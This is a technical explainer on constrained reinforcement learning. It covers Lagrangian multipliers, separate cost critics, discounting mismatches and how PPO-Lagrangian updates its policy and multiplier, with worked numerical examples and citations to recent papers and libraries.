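# Separate cost critics and Lagrangian constrained policy optimization

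## What problem do constrained reinforcement learning methods solve?

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separately measured cost, such as collisions or broken rules, under a limit the designer sets in advance. Most experiments in the field use simulated robots, though later work applied the same methods to language models.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number as its reward and arrives in a new state. One complete run of this loop, from start to termination, is an episode. The agent's rule for acting is its policy, $\pi$, which gives a probability for each available action in every state. Training tries to raise the expected total reward per episode:

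$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\bigr]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the episodes the policy produces, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy is usually a neural network, and policy-gradient methods train it directly. They run some episodes, estimate which actions led to more reward than the policy usually gets from the same state, and adjust the network's parameters to make those actions more likely.

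Constrained methods add a second number at each step, the cost $c_t$, and keep it apart from the reward. Summing it in the same way gives the expected cost per episode, $J_C(\pi)$. The designer chooses a cost limit $d$, and the problem becomes:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the methods work.

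Discounting makes later collisions count for less, so a limit on discounted cost is not quite a limit on the number of collisions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 counts for only about 0.05 of a collision at the start. Benchmarks can avoid this by using undiscounted cost. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, a policy counts as safe when its undiscounted cost per episode stays below 25.

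### Why set a limit when a penalty would be simpler?

The obvious alternative is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) defines this penalised reward at each step as $r_t - \lambda c_t$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses $\lambda$ before training and keeps it constant. Any standard algorithm can then train on the penalised reward, but the designer has to know the right $\lambda$ in advance.

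OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a suite of simulated robot tasks, illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable even after the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain that no one can check before running the algorithm which penalty weight corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything.

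The limit $d$ is measured in units of behaviour, such as collisions per episode, so people can debate whether it is acceptable without having seen the reward function. The weight $\lambda$ is measured in reward per collision. If an engineer doubles every reward, the right weight also doubles, but the acceptable number of collisions does not change.

Nor can the designer read the weight off the rough size of the numbers involved. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an adjusted multiplier with a fixed one on several simulated tasks. The fixed value is 0.3 for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant, two simulated walking robots. Yet the returns on both tasks are in the 200s and the costs are around 4, so a designer who copied the weight from one to the other would have been off by a factor of more than thirty. (In fairness to fixed penalties, the adjusted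 and fixed versions then performed about equally well on HalfCheetah, with returns of 220.8 and 218.5. The trouble lies in finding the weight, and much less in using it once found.)

Finding a suitable penalty weight can take many training runs. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties across deep learning, gives two examples from outside reinforcement learning. The first was to train a network with at least half its parameters removed. Searching for a suitable penalty by bisection took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the problem in one. In the second, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, but 15 of the same 20 values did when used as step sizes for adjusting a multiplier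 during training. The paper concedes that a finer search might well have found a good penalty between 1 and 2.15, so this is evidence that tuning is laborious, but it doesn't prove that no weight works.

Adjusting the multiplier still leaves some choices about its size. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset, with a ceiling on the multiplier. With the ceiling at 2, average cost was more than 8 times the limit on a task called CarCircle and more than 13 times the limit on DroneCircle. Raising the ceiling to 5 brought DroneCircle's average cost well under the limit. But on tasks where cost was already low, a high ceiling could reduce reward unnecessarily.

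Limits are also open to reasonable objections. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that setting the threshold often takes a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is the more natural choice for a soft preference with no clear threshold. This seems right, since a limit is attractive when someone can state beforehand how much is too much. If nobody can, choosing $d$ is about as arbitrary as choosing $\lambda$.

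Constraints may only move the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function, since a limit on cost does not prevent harms that the cost function fails to measure. Ray and colleagues conjecture that splitting the specification into "do"s and "don't"s should still help. A cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next.

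### The Lagrangian

Constrained methods often still use a weight on cost. What changes is where the weight comes from. The standard tool is the Lagrangian, which folds the limit into a single expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The weight $\lambda$ is now called the multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so the policy that maximises $L$ also maximises the penalised reward from before.

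Suppose an opponent chooses $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than make the penalty term zero, which leaves $J_R$. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

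For a broad class of these problems, it doesn't matter whether the policy or the multiplier is chosen first. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that there is no duality gap. This means that if one computes the highest achievable $L$ for each multiplier, the smallest of these values equals the best reward under the limit. The multiplier that gives this smallest value is the "right" one.

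At that point $\lambda$ is the extra reward the agent could gain per unit of extra allowed cost, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as a price. If the best policy already keeps cost below $d$ without any penalty, raising $d$ adds no reward and the right multiplier is zero.

### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a risky action, with reward 10 and cost 1, and a safe action, with reward 4 and cost 0. The cost limit is $d = 0.2$.

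The policy is one number, the probability $p$ of taking the risk. Expected reward is $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$, and expected cost is $p$. Expected reward rises with $p$, so the best policy takes the risk as often as the limit allows, 20% of the time, for an expected reward of $4 + 6 \times 0.2 = 5.2$.

To find the right multiplier, relax the limit a little. With $d = 0.3$ the agent could earn 5.8, which is 0.6 more reward for 0.1 more cost. The price is therefore 6. The Lagrangian gives the same answer:

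$$L(p, \lambda) = 4 + (6 - \lambda)\,p + 0.2\lambda$$

For each $\lambda$, the best $p$ depends only on the sign of $6 - \lambda$.

| Multiplier | Risky action after penalty | Safe action | Best behaviour | Reward | Cost | Highest $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | always take the risk | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | always take the risk | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | indifferent | 4 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 5.2 |
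| 7 | 3 | 4 | never take the risk | 4 | 0 | 5.4 |

The last column reaches its minimum of 5.2 at a multiplier of 6, and 5.2 is also the best reward under the limit, as Altman's result requires. But with any fixed weight below 6, the agent takes the risk every time, at five times the allowed cost, while with any weight above 6 it never takes the risk and gives up 1.2 of reward. At exactly 6, all values of $p$ give the same penalised reward, so the agent has no reason to choose the one the designer wants.

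So knowing the right multiplier is not enough to recover the right policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) calls the belief that it is enough the "scalarization fallacy" and compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent no way to profit by changing strategy. Similarly, among the policies that tie at $\lambda = 6$, only the 20% policy leaves the opponent no way to profit by changing the multiplier.

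The example also shows why the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits Altman's book with this result and with showing that, with $n$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states. Even so, an engineer may find it hard to defend a system that decides at random whether to take a risk.

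The all-or-nothing behaviour is partly an artefact of having only two actions. In a finite CMDP, the best achievable reward, plotted against allowed cost, is a chain of straight segments whose corners are policies that do not randomise. A fixed weight generally selects a corner, but the limit usually falls between two corners. Here there are only two corners, and they are far apart. A driving agent could also slow down a bit or leave more room, which would add corners and might let some fixed weight get quite close to the limit.

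However, having more options does not always help. Ramirez and colleagues analyse a problem with a continuum of options: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ below some level between 0 and 1. With a penalty weight below 1, the solution ignores the constraint completely, and with a weight above 1, it has the worst possible performance. At exactly 1, these two extremes tie, but the desired solution still does not minimise the penalised objective because this problem, unlike the two-action one, does not allow mixing.

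PPO-Lagrangian and Safe RLHF adjust the multiplier during training, raising it when measured cost is above $d$ and lowering it when cost is below $d$. In the two-action example, the better action changes each time the multiplier crosses 6, which is one source of the oscillation these methods are known for.

### The limit holds on average

The constraint $J_C(\pi) \le d$ limits expected cost, so single episodes can exceed the limit. In the two-action example, four in five episodes cost nothing and one in five costs 1, so the average cost is 0.2 and the policy satisfies the constraint.

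Average cost can also hide very costly episodes in benchmark results. *CRAX* averages cost over 128 evaluation episodes before comparing it with the limit of 25. A policy with 16 episodes at a cost of 190 and 112 at zero would average 23.75 and count as safe. A milder version of this problem occurs in experiments. *SHAPO* (2026) tests a modification of existing safe-learning algorithms on two simulated walking robots. It found that the original and modified versions both lowered average cost, but only the modified versions consistently shrank the tail of very costly episodes.

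Designers who care about single episodes can write stricter constraints. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes chance constraints, which cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a given amount. If the two-action agent may exceed a cost of 0.2 in at most 5% of episodes, it can take the risk only 5% of the time, and its expected reward falls from 5.2 to 4.3. Kushwaha and colleagues discuss constraints that must hold at every step, such as limits on the torque on a robot's joints, where exceeding the safe level even once can permanently damage the hardware.

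*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes an intermediate constraint that bounds the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach. An ordinary CMDP lets a policy incur very high costs in a rare situation if costs in common situations are low enough to keep the overall expected cost within its limit. The stricter constraint also limits the expected future cost within the rare situation.

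One can also keep the ordinary CMDP and set $d = 0$. If cost is never negative, an average cost of zero means that episodes with positive cost have probability zero. In the two-action example, this leaves only the safe action, which has a reward of 4.

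## Why give costs their own critic?

Episode totals are a poor guide to which actions led to more reward or cost than usual. If a car crashes at step 300, most of its 300 actions had nothing to do with the crash. PPO-Lagrangian and similar methods therefore train critics, networks that predict future totals from a given state. The reward critic $V_R(s)$ predicts the discounted reward from state $s$ onwards, and the cost critic $V_C(s)$ predicts the discounted cost.

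Critics learn from temporal-difference errors, which compare the prediction for one state with what happens next:

$$\delta^R_t = r_t + \gamma V_R(s_{t+1}) - V_R(s_t), \qquad \delta^C_t = c_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t)$$

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, and the cost critic predicts 0.2 for a car heading towards a wall. If the car accelerates and the prediction rises to 0.6, the error is $0 + 0.99 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.394$, although the car has not hit anything yet. If it brakes and the prediction falls to 0.05, the error is about $-0.15$. The agent can therefore learn that accelerating was dangerous even from an episode without a crash.

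Tetteh and Fleming point out in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) that collision cost in driving benchmarks appears only at the moment of collision, but that a cost critic can predict it from earlier states. The multiplier cannot do this because it is a single number for all states and changes only after the episodes end.

A single temporal-difference error relies heavily on the critic's next prediction. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) also counts later errors, with shrinking weights:

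$$A^C_t = \delta^C_t + (\gamma\eta)\,\delta^C_{t+1} + (\gamma\eta)^2\,\delta^C_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The reward advantage $A^R_t$ has the same form. The trace parameter $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1 (most papers call it $\lambda$, which is also the symbol for the multiplier). At $\eta = 0$ the advantage is one temporal-difference error, which has little noise but is biased by the critic's errors. At $\eta = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted cost that actually followed minus the critic's original prediction. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. In OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, the standard training target for each critic is its old prediction plus the advantage.

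PPO-Lagrangian then combines the two advantages, essentially as $A^R_t - \lambda A^C_t$, and makes actions with a positive result more likely.

### One critic or two?

It isn't obvious that this needs two critics. For a fixed policy and a fixed $\lambda$, the discounted sum of $r_t - \lambda c_t$ is the discounted sum of rewards minus $\lambda$ times the discounted sum of costs, so

$$V_\lambda(s) = V_R(s) - \lambda V_C(s)$$

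The same is true of the temporal-difference errors and the advantages, provided reward and cost share $\gamma$ and $\eta$. With exact values, one critic trained on $r - \lambda c$ gives the same policy update as two separate critics. This also holds for approximate critics that are weighted sums of fixed features, fitted to observed totals by least squares, because fitting the penalised totals gives exactly the reward fit minus $\lambda$ times the cost fit. Any benefit of a second critic must therefore come from training while $\lambda$ changes, from approximating values with neural networks, or from treating reward and cost differently.

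Take a state with $V_R = 10$ and $V_C = 4$. At $\lambda = 1$ the combined value is 6. If the multiplier rises to 3, the combined value falls to $-2$, and a single critic that had learned 6 perfectly is now wrong by 8. With separate critics, the algorithm simply computes $10 - 3 \times 4$. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, give this as their reason for separate outputs: when the multiplier changes, the two estimates stay valid. (They stay valid for the same policy. Once the policy changes, both need retraining, as a single critic would.)

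Changing the multiplier by $\Delta\lambda$ shifts the combined value by $\Delta\lambda \times V_C(s)$, so the combined critic's error is largest in the most dangerous states. Because the error differs between states, it doesn't cancel when the algorithm compares one state with the next, as a constant error nearly would. In the example of the car and the wall, a critic trained at $\lambda = 1$ understates the penalty for the growing danger by a factor of three when $\lambda$ reaches 3, until further training corrects it.

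How much this matters depends on how fast the multiplier moves. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* uses a single critic and deals with the moving target by keeping the multiplier slow. Its convergence proof has three speeds: the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest of all, so that the critic can treat the other two as constant. In its robot experiments the learning rate was $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ for the critic and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the multiplier. (The policy's rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$, twice the critic's, so the experiments did not follow the order in the proof.)

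Other multipliers change much faster. Shmueli and Shperberg tried several update rules on a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight, with a limit of zero casualties. The multiplier reached only 0.54 after 100,000 steps under a slow rule, but passed 8 within 600 steps under a controller that responded directly to the size of the violation. A single critic could probably have kept up with the multiplier under the slow rule, but I would not expect it to do so under the controller.

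The experiments in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* show that one critic can work. In a grid world, a rover had to reach a goal while keeping its probability of crashing below a limit. The method learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method with no critic. On six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average torque, its final average torque was between 15.2% and 26.7%, slightly above the limit on three of them. On HalfCheetah, a fixed penalty of 0.1 cut torque to 13.9% but gave a reward of $-0.4$, while the adjusted multiplier gave 1,547 with torque at 26.7%. On Walker2d, the same fixed penalty gave more reward than the adjusted multiplier (823.5 against 591.6) and used less torque.

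None of these experiments included a version with two critics. Shmueli and Shperberg compare their full method with one that has neither a cost critic nor a multiplier, and the full method ended with two to three fewer casualties on one StarCraft map and about one fewer on another. Because the comparison removes both parts at once, it doesn't show whether one critic would have done as well as two. A direct test would keep the discount and the multiplier's path the same and change only the number of critics. If the moving target is the real problem, the gap between one critic and two should widen as the multiplier changes faster.

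### Separate settings for cost

Separate critics can use different settings for reward and cost, which a single critic has to treat alike. OmniSafe has one trace parameter for reward and another for cost, though both critics share one discount factor. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for SafePO, another library of safe learning algorithms, lists a discount of 0.99 and the same value, 0.95, for both trace parameters, so its listed settings don't use this flexibility.

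Scale matters more. When its standardisation options are on, OmniSafe divides reward advantages by their standard deviation, $\sigma$, but only subtracts the mean from cost advantages. Doubling every reward then leaves the right multiplier unchanged, but the effective weight on cost is $\lambda\sigma$ in the original reward units, so it changes with the spread of reward advantages even if $\lambda$ stays fixed. Shmueli and Shperberg standardise both advantages, so that a multiplier of 1 gives them equal weight. When costs are very rare, however, the standard deviation of the cost advantages may be close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies noise.

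The critics can also have different inputs. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) assigns a cost to a team of agents only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far in the episode. Future cost depends on that worst violation, so the cost critics receive its value as an extra input, which the reward critic does not need.

A separate cost critic also lets an engineer inspect the predicted cost. A combined value of $-2$ at $\lambda = 3$ could come from a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, or from a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and only the first state is dangerous. According to OmniSafe's *Base On-policy Algorithms*, the library logs the cost critic's average prediction alongside the measured cost per episode. These two numbers should differ even if the critic is perfect. An agent that incurs 0.025 of cost per step has a cost of 25 over 1,000 steps, but with a discount factor of $\gamma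 = 0.99$, the correct prediction is about 2.5 for most of the episode.

### Delayed costs

At $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting cuts a cost 500 steps ahead to 0.7% of its size. GAE shortens the effective horizon further. With $\eta = 0.95$, each later temporal-difference error has $\gamma\eta = 0.9405$ times the weight of the one before, and the weights add up to $1/(1 - 0.9405) \approx 17$. The advantage therefore uses roughly 17 steps of observed data and relies on the critic for anything later.

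The multiplier, by contrast, usually responds to undiscounted cost. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code updates the multiplier using the logged cost per episode, which is the sum of the raw step costs. The example in SafePO's *Logger* adds them up in the same way. Tetteh and Fleming, who train with OmniSafe at $\gamma = 0.99$, also write the multiplier's input as a plain sum over the episode. This suits limits stated as totals per episode, but the policy and the multiplier then respond to different quantities. Shmueli and Shperberg, whose method has the same mismatch, note that the two updates are not gradients of one objective, even with an exact model of the environment.

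If costs arrive at a steady rate, the mismatch is fairly harmless, because the discounted and undiscounted totals rise and fall together and the multiplier can compensate for the constant factor between them.

Despite the mismatch, the policy can still take account of costs late in an episode, because the algorithm computes an advantage at each step, looking forward from that step. If an action at step 890 causes a crash at step 900, discounting still leaves 90% of the cost. Discounting weakens the link between a cost and a decision made long before it.

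For example, suppose a robot can take a shortcut at step 400 that earns 5 extra reward immediately but leads to a cost of 10 at step 900, with no way to avoid it in between. Without discounting, the shortcut stops being worthwhile once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost counts for only 0.066 at step 400, so $\lambda$ has to exceed 76. The measured cost still includes the full 10, and the multiplier keeps rising as long as average cost is above the limit. By the time it is high enough to deter the shortcut, the agent will refuse an immediate cost of 1 unless it brings at least 76 reward. The agent may well become far too cautious about immediate costs before it stops taking the shortcut.

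Each update raises the multiplier in proportion to how far cost exceeds the limit, so if the multiplier stops growing, the average excess must shrink towards zero. Shmueli and Shperberg prove a version of this for their method. A multiplier based on measured cost can therefore settle only where the policy meets the real limit. But the result does not guarantee that the multiplier will settle, or that the policy will earn as much reward as the limit allows.

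*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* has a similar mismatch by design. Its multiplier depends on the original constraint, such as average torque or the probability of a crash, while its critic learns a discounted penalty. The convergence theorem assumes that every policy at a local minimum of the discounted penalty also satisfies the original constraint. This is plausible for torque, since a robot that applies no torque minimises both the average torque and the discounted penalty. Where the assumption fails, the paper warns that the discounted penalty may be unsafe to rely on, and suggests estimating the original constraint directly from complete episodes, which is noisier and needs more samples.

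Another remedy is to stop discounting cost. Zheng and colleagues do this for constraints that a whole team shares, such as the requirement that a package pushed by three robots stay clear of obstacles. The cost at each step is the increase in the worst violation so far, so the costs sum to the worst violation of the episode. If the violation reaches 0.3 at step 100 and 0.5 at step 400, the costs are 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5. Discounting at 0.99 per step would reduce the sum to 0.11, and the same violations would count for more if they happened earlier. The method keeps a discount of 0.99 for each robot's own clearance from obstacles, where the limit applies to the average violation per step.

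With one obstacle, this method delivered the package without a violation in 35.6% of test episodes, compared with 7.0% for a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian. The undiscounted cost probably does not explain the gap, because the method also assigns more blame to agents whose actions influenced the violation more, and a variant that kept the same costs but split the blame equally succeeded in only 0.2% of episodes. No experiment in the paper varies only the discount.

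Removing the discount also has a limited effect while the trace parameter stays below 1. At $\gamma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.95$, the weights in GAE add up to 20, only slightly more than the earlier 17. The cost critic must now predict costs hundreds of steps away, and the advantage still relies on those predictions almost as much. Setting both parameters to 1 removes this reliance but brings back the noise of complete episodes. Some language-model software does this for reward, such as ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.ppo_advantage* module, where both default to 1.0.

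### When the cost critic is wrong

Rare costs give the critic little to learn from. Tetteh and Fleming collect 20,000 steps per update, which is 20 full episodes in their racing task. If one episode in 200 ended in a crash, only about one update in ten would include a crash. A critic that always predicted zero would be nearly right on more than 99.9% of steps, so its average error would be misleadingly low.

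With such a critic, the policy would still learn from crashes, because the temporal-difference errors include measured costs. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, a crash of cost 1 still adds 0.35 to the cost advantage of the action 17 steps earlier and 0.05 to that of the action 50 steps earlier. But the policy would learn nothing from near misses, and much less about early decisions that lead to a crash.

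Tetteh and Fleming looked for advance warning elsewhere. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to compare frames from the racing task with descriptions of an imminent crash. The scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision. Even if they had, the method would have lost the timing of the warning, because it averaged the scores over each round of training before using them to adjust the multiplier.

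Doubling the multiplier corrects a critic that predicts half the true cost everywhere, but no multiplier will help if the critic fails to predict the cost of one particular action. In the earlier two-action example, suppose the agent learns only from predicted costs, and the predicted cost of the risky action is zero. The risky action then looks better by 10 to 4 at every multiplier, so the agent always takes it, the measured cost stays at 1, and the multiplier rises forever. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem that fails in this way. Their method is more exposed to this failure than PPO-Lagrangian because it trains the policy on episodes from a learned simulator, using predicted costs instead of measured ones.

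Over 14-step windows, the simulated cost was lower than the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, and about a third too low on the two tasks examined under the learned multiplier. This comparison used the simulator's own predicted step costs, so the critic was not the main cause of the gap. On the StarCraft battle, those predictions were off by less than 1% on recorded data, which suggests that most of the error came from the simulator's predictions of what would happen next. Despite being too low, the cost estimates ranked actions well enough to make the policy safer. Compared with ignoring cost, giving cost and reward advantages equal weight cut average casualties from 5.28 to 1.75 and raised the win rate from 63% to 97%.

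One numerical drawback of separate critics is that the multiplier magnifies the cost critic's errors. At $\lambda = 3$, an error of 1 in $V_C$ becomes an error of 3 in the combined value.

A separate cost critic usually adds little memory or computation for simulated robots. OmniSafe stores three more numbers per step for cost (a prediction, an advantage and a training target) and trains a second network. The critic for the robot tasks in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* has two hidden layers of 64 units, so a second one would be small. Shmueli and Shperberg reduce the extra computation by using one network with two outputs, though the reward and cost predictions then have to share the capacity of the same layers. For a language model, where the critic may be as large as the policy, a second critic adds substantial memory and computation, and some newer methods use no critic at all.

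## How does PPO-Lagrangian train the policy and the multiplier?

PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Ray and colleagues built it as a baseline for Safety Gym. One training iteration has seven steps:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record every state, action, reward and cost.
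2. Average the total cost of the completed episodes to get the measured cost, $\hat{J}_C$.
3. Use the two critics to compute a reward advantage $A^R$ and a cost advantage $A^C$ for every recorded action.
4. Combine them into one advantage, $A = (A^R - \lambda A^C)/(1 + \lambda)$.
5. Take many small gradient steps on the policy, using PPO's clipped objective, to make actions with positive $A$ more likely and actions with negative $A$ less likely.
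6. Fit both critics to their new training targets.
7. Update the multiplier to $\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr)$, where $\eta_\lambda$ is the multiplier's learning rate.

Each training run in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) had 1,750 iterations and collected 20,000 steps per iteration, for a total of 35 million steps.

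The clipping in step 5 works on the ratio $\rho$ between the new policy's probability for an action and the old policy's. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. At the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops improving once a good action has become 20% more likely or a bad one 20% less likely. Ratios can still drift outside this range, because all actions share one network and a step aimed at one action moves the others. OmniSafe therefore has an option to end step 5 early if the policy as a whole has changed too much.

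Implementations differ in what they clip. OmniSafe combines the advantages before clipping, as in step 4. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) clips the reward and cost terms separately. The open-source library FSRL clips the reward term but not the cost term, so a penalty can keep lowering the probability of a costly action after that probability has fallen by 20%. Within the clipping range, all three give the same gradient.

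### One iteration in numbers

Suppose $\lambda = 2$, and one recorded action has $A^R = 1.2$ and $A^C = 0.5$. It earned more than the policy usually does from that state, but it also cost more. Its combined advantage is

$$\frac{1.2 - 2 \times 0.5}{1 + 2} \approx +0.067$$

so PPO makes it slightly more likely. Measured cost in this iteration was 40, the limit is 25 and the multiplier's learning rate is 0.035. The multiplier therefore rises to $2 + 0.035 \times (40 - 25) = 2.525$. If the same action comes up in the next iteration with the same two advantages, the combined value is

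$$\frac{1.2 - 2.525 \times 0.5}{1 + 2.525} \approx -0.018$$

and PPO now makes it less likely. The sign changes at $\lambda = 1.2/0.5 = 2.4$, which is the action's extra reward per unit of extra cost. Other actions have other break-even points, so a rising multiplier first discourages the ones that earn least for the cost they incur.

The limit $d$ appears only in step 7. With $\lambda = 2$, the policy update for this action is the same whether the policy's measured cost is 5 or 500. A policy far over the limit can therefore keep learning costly behaviour until the multiplier is large enough to stop it.

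*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and Liu, 2026) tries to bring the limit into the policy update as well. It constrains the average power of an underwater vehicle's thrusters, and subtracts the power budget from each step's cost before computing the cost advantage. According to the paper, this makes the advantage positive when the vehicle is over budget. But in episodes of fixed length, the subtraction lowers an accurate critic's prediction by the same amount as the observed cost, so the advantage doesn't change.

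Some implementations, such as OmniSafe, update the multiplier (step 7) before the policy. In the example, OmniSafe would already use a multiplier of 2.525 on the batch that had a cost of 40, so the action would become less likely one iteration sooner.

The optimiser makes a larger difference. SafePO updates the multiplier with Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Adam's first step is about 0.035 whether cost exceeds the limit by 15 or by 150, so the multiplier would go from 2 to 2.035 and the action's advantage would stay positive. If cost stayed at 40, Adam would need twelve updates to move the multiplier past 2.4, whereas the plain rule needs one. Multipliers can therefore move at very different speeds in two papers that report the same learning rate.

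### Where the update comes from

The rule in step 7, called dual ascent, lowers the Lagrangian $L$ by a small step in $\lambda$ at each iteration, as the opponent described earlier would. (Ray and colleagues describe the same update as gradient descent on $\lambda$. The word "ascent" comes from writing the original problem as a minimisation, which flips the sign.)

In the earlier two-action example, the highest achievable $L$ fell from 10 to 6 as the multiplier rose from 0 to 5, a slope of $-0.8$. The slope is the limit minus the cost of the best policy, which here is $0.2 - 1$. Between multipliers of 6 and 7, the best policy had a cost of 0, so the slope was $0.2 - 0 = 0.2$. Each dual ascent step moves the multiplier downhill on this curve, towards the right value of 6, where the curve is lowest.

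The $\max$ in the rule keeps the multiplier from going below zero, since a negative multiplier would reward the agent for incurring cost. If cost stays below the limit, the multiplier falls to zero and the method becomes ordinary PPO. In the example, a measured cost of 20 would lower the multiplier by 0.175 per iteration, so it would fall from 2.525 to zero in 15 iterations.

The multiplier can rise much more in one iteration than it can fall, because cost cannot go below zero. With a limit of 25, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.875, but a measured cost of 200 would raise it by 6.1.

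### Why divide by 1 + λ?

Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ does not change the sign of any advantage or the best policy for a given multiplier. It changes the size of the update. Stooke and colleagues introduce it because a large multiplier can otherwise change the policy's parameters so much that learning becomes unstable. After the division, the weights on reward and cost always sum to 1:

| Multiplier | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
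|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A drawback of the division is that the agent learns less from reward while the multiplier is high. Without it, reward keeps a weight of 1 and only the weight on cost grows.

It is less clear how much the division matters in practice. PPO's clipping already limits how much the policy changes, and Adam, if it also trains the policy, removes most of the effect of any constant factor. Wang and colleagues leave the division out, and their vehicles still used less power than under two comparison methods in all twelve combinations of vehicle and task. But their costs are in hundreds or thousands of watts, so they probably needed a multiplier far below 1, where dividing by $1 + \lambda$ does almost nothing.

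### Why should the multiplier be slow?

Dual ascent is only guaranteed to move downhill if the measured cost belongs to the best policy for the current multiplier. In practice, the policy is always still adapting to the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues credit a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar with showing that the multiplier converges to its optimal value if the policy and critic learn on a faster timescale. This two-timescale requirement usually means that all the learning rates shrink during training, with the multiplier's shrinking fast enough that its ratio to the policy's goes to zero. The policy then has time to adapt almost fully between changes in the multiplier.

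If the multiplier changes too quickly, the measured cost mostly reflects the policy's response to older multiplier values. The multiplier can then keep rising after it has passed the right value, which is one source of overshoot. Updating the multiplier slowly also averages out noise in the measured cost.

Deep reinforcement learning rarely meets the formal requirement, because most implementations keep the learning rates constant. Spoor and colleagues set the multiplier's rate to 0.035 and the policy's to 0.0003. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the multiplier adapts faster, because it takes one step per iteration while the policy takes up to about 400, making up to 20 passes over the data in batches of 1,024. The rates also apply to quantities in different units. A more useful measure is how far the cost moves in response to one change in the multiplier before the next change,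 which can't be determined from the settings alone.

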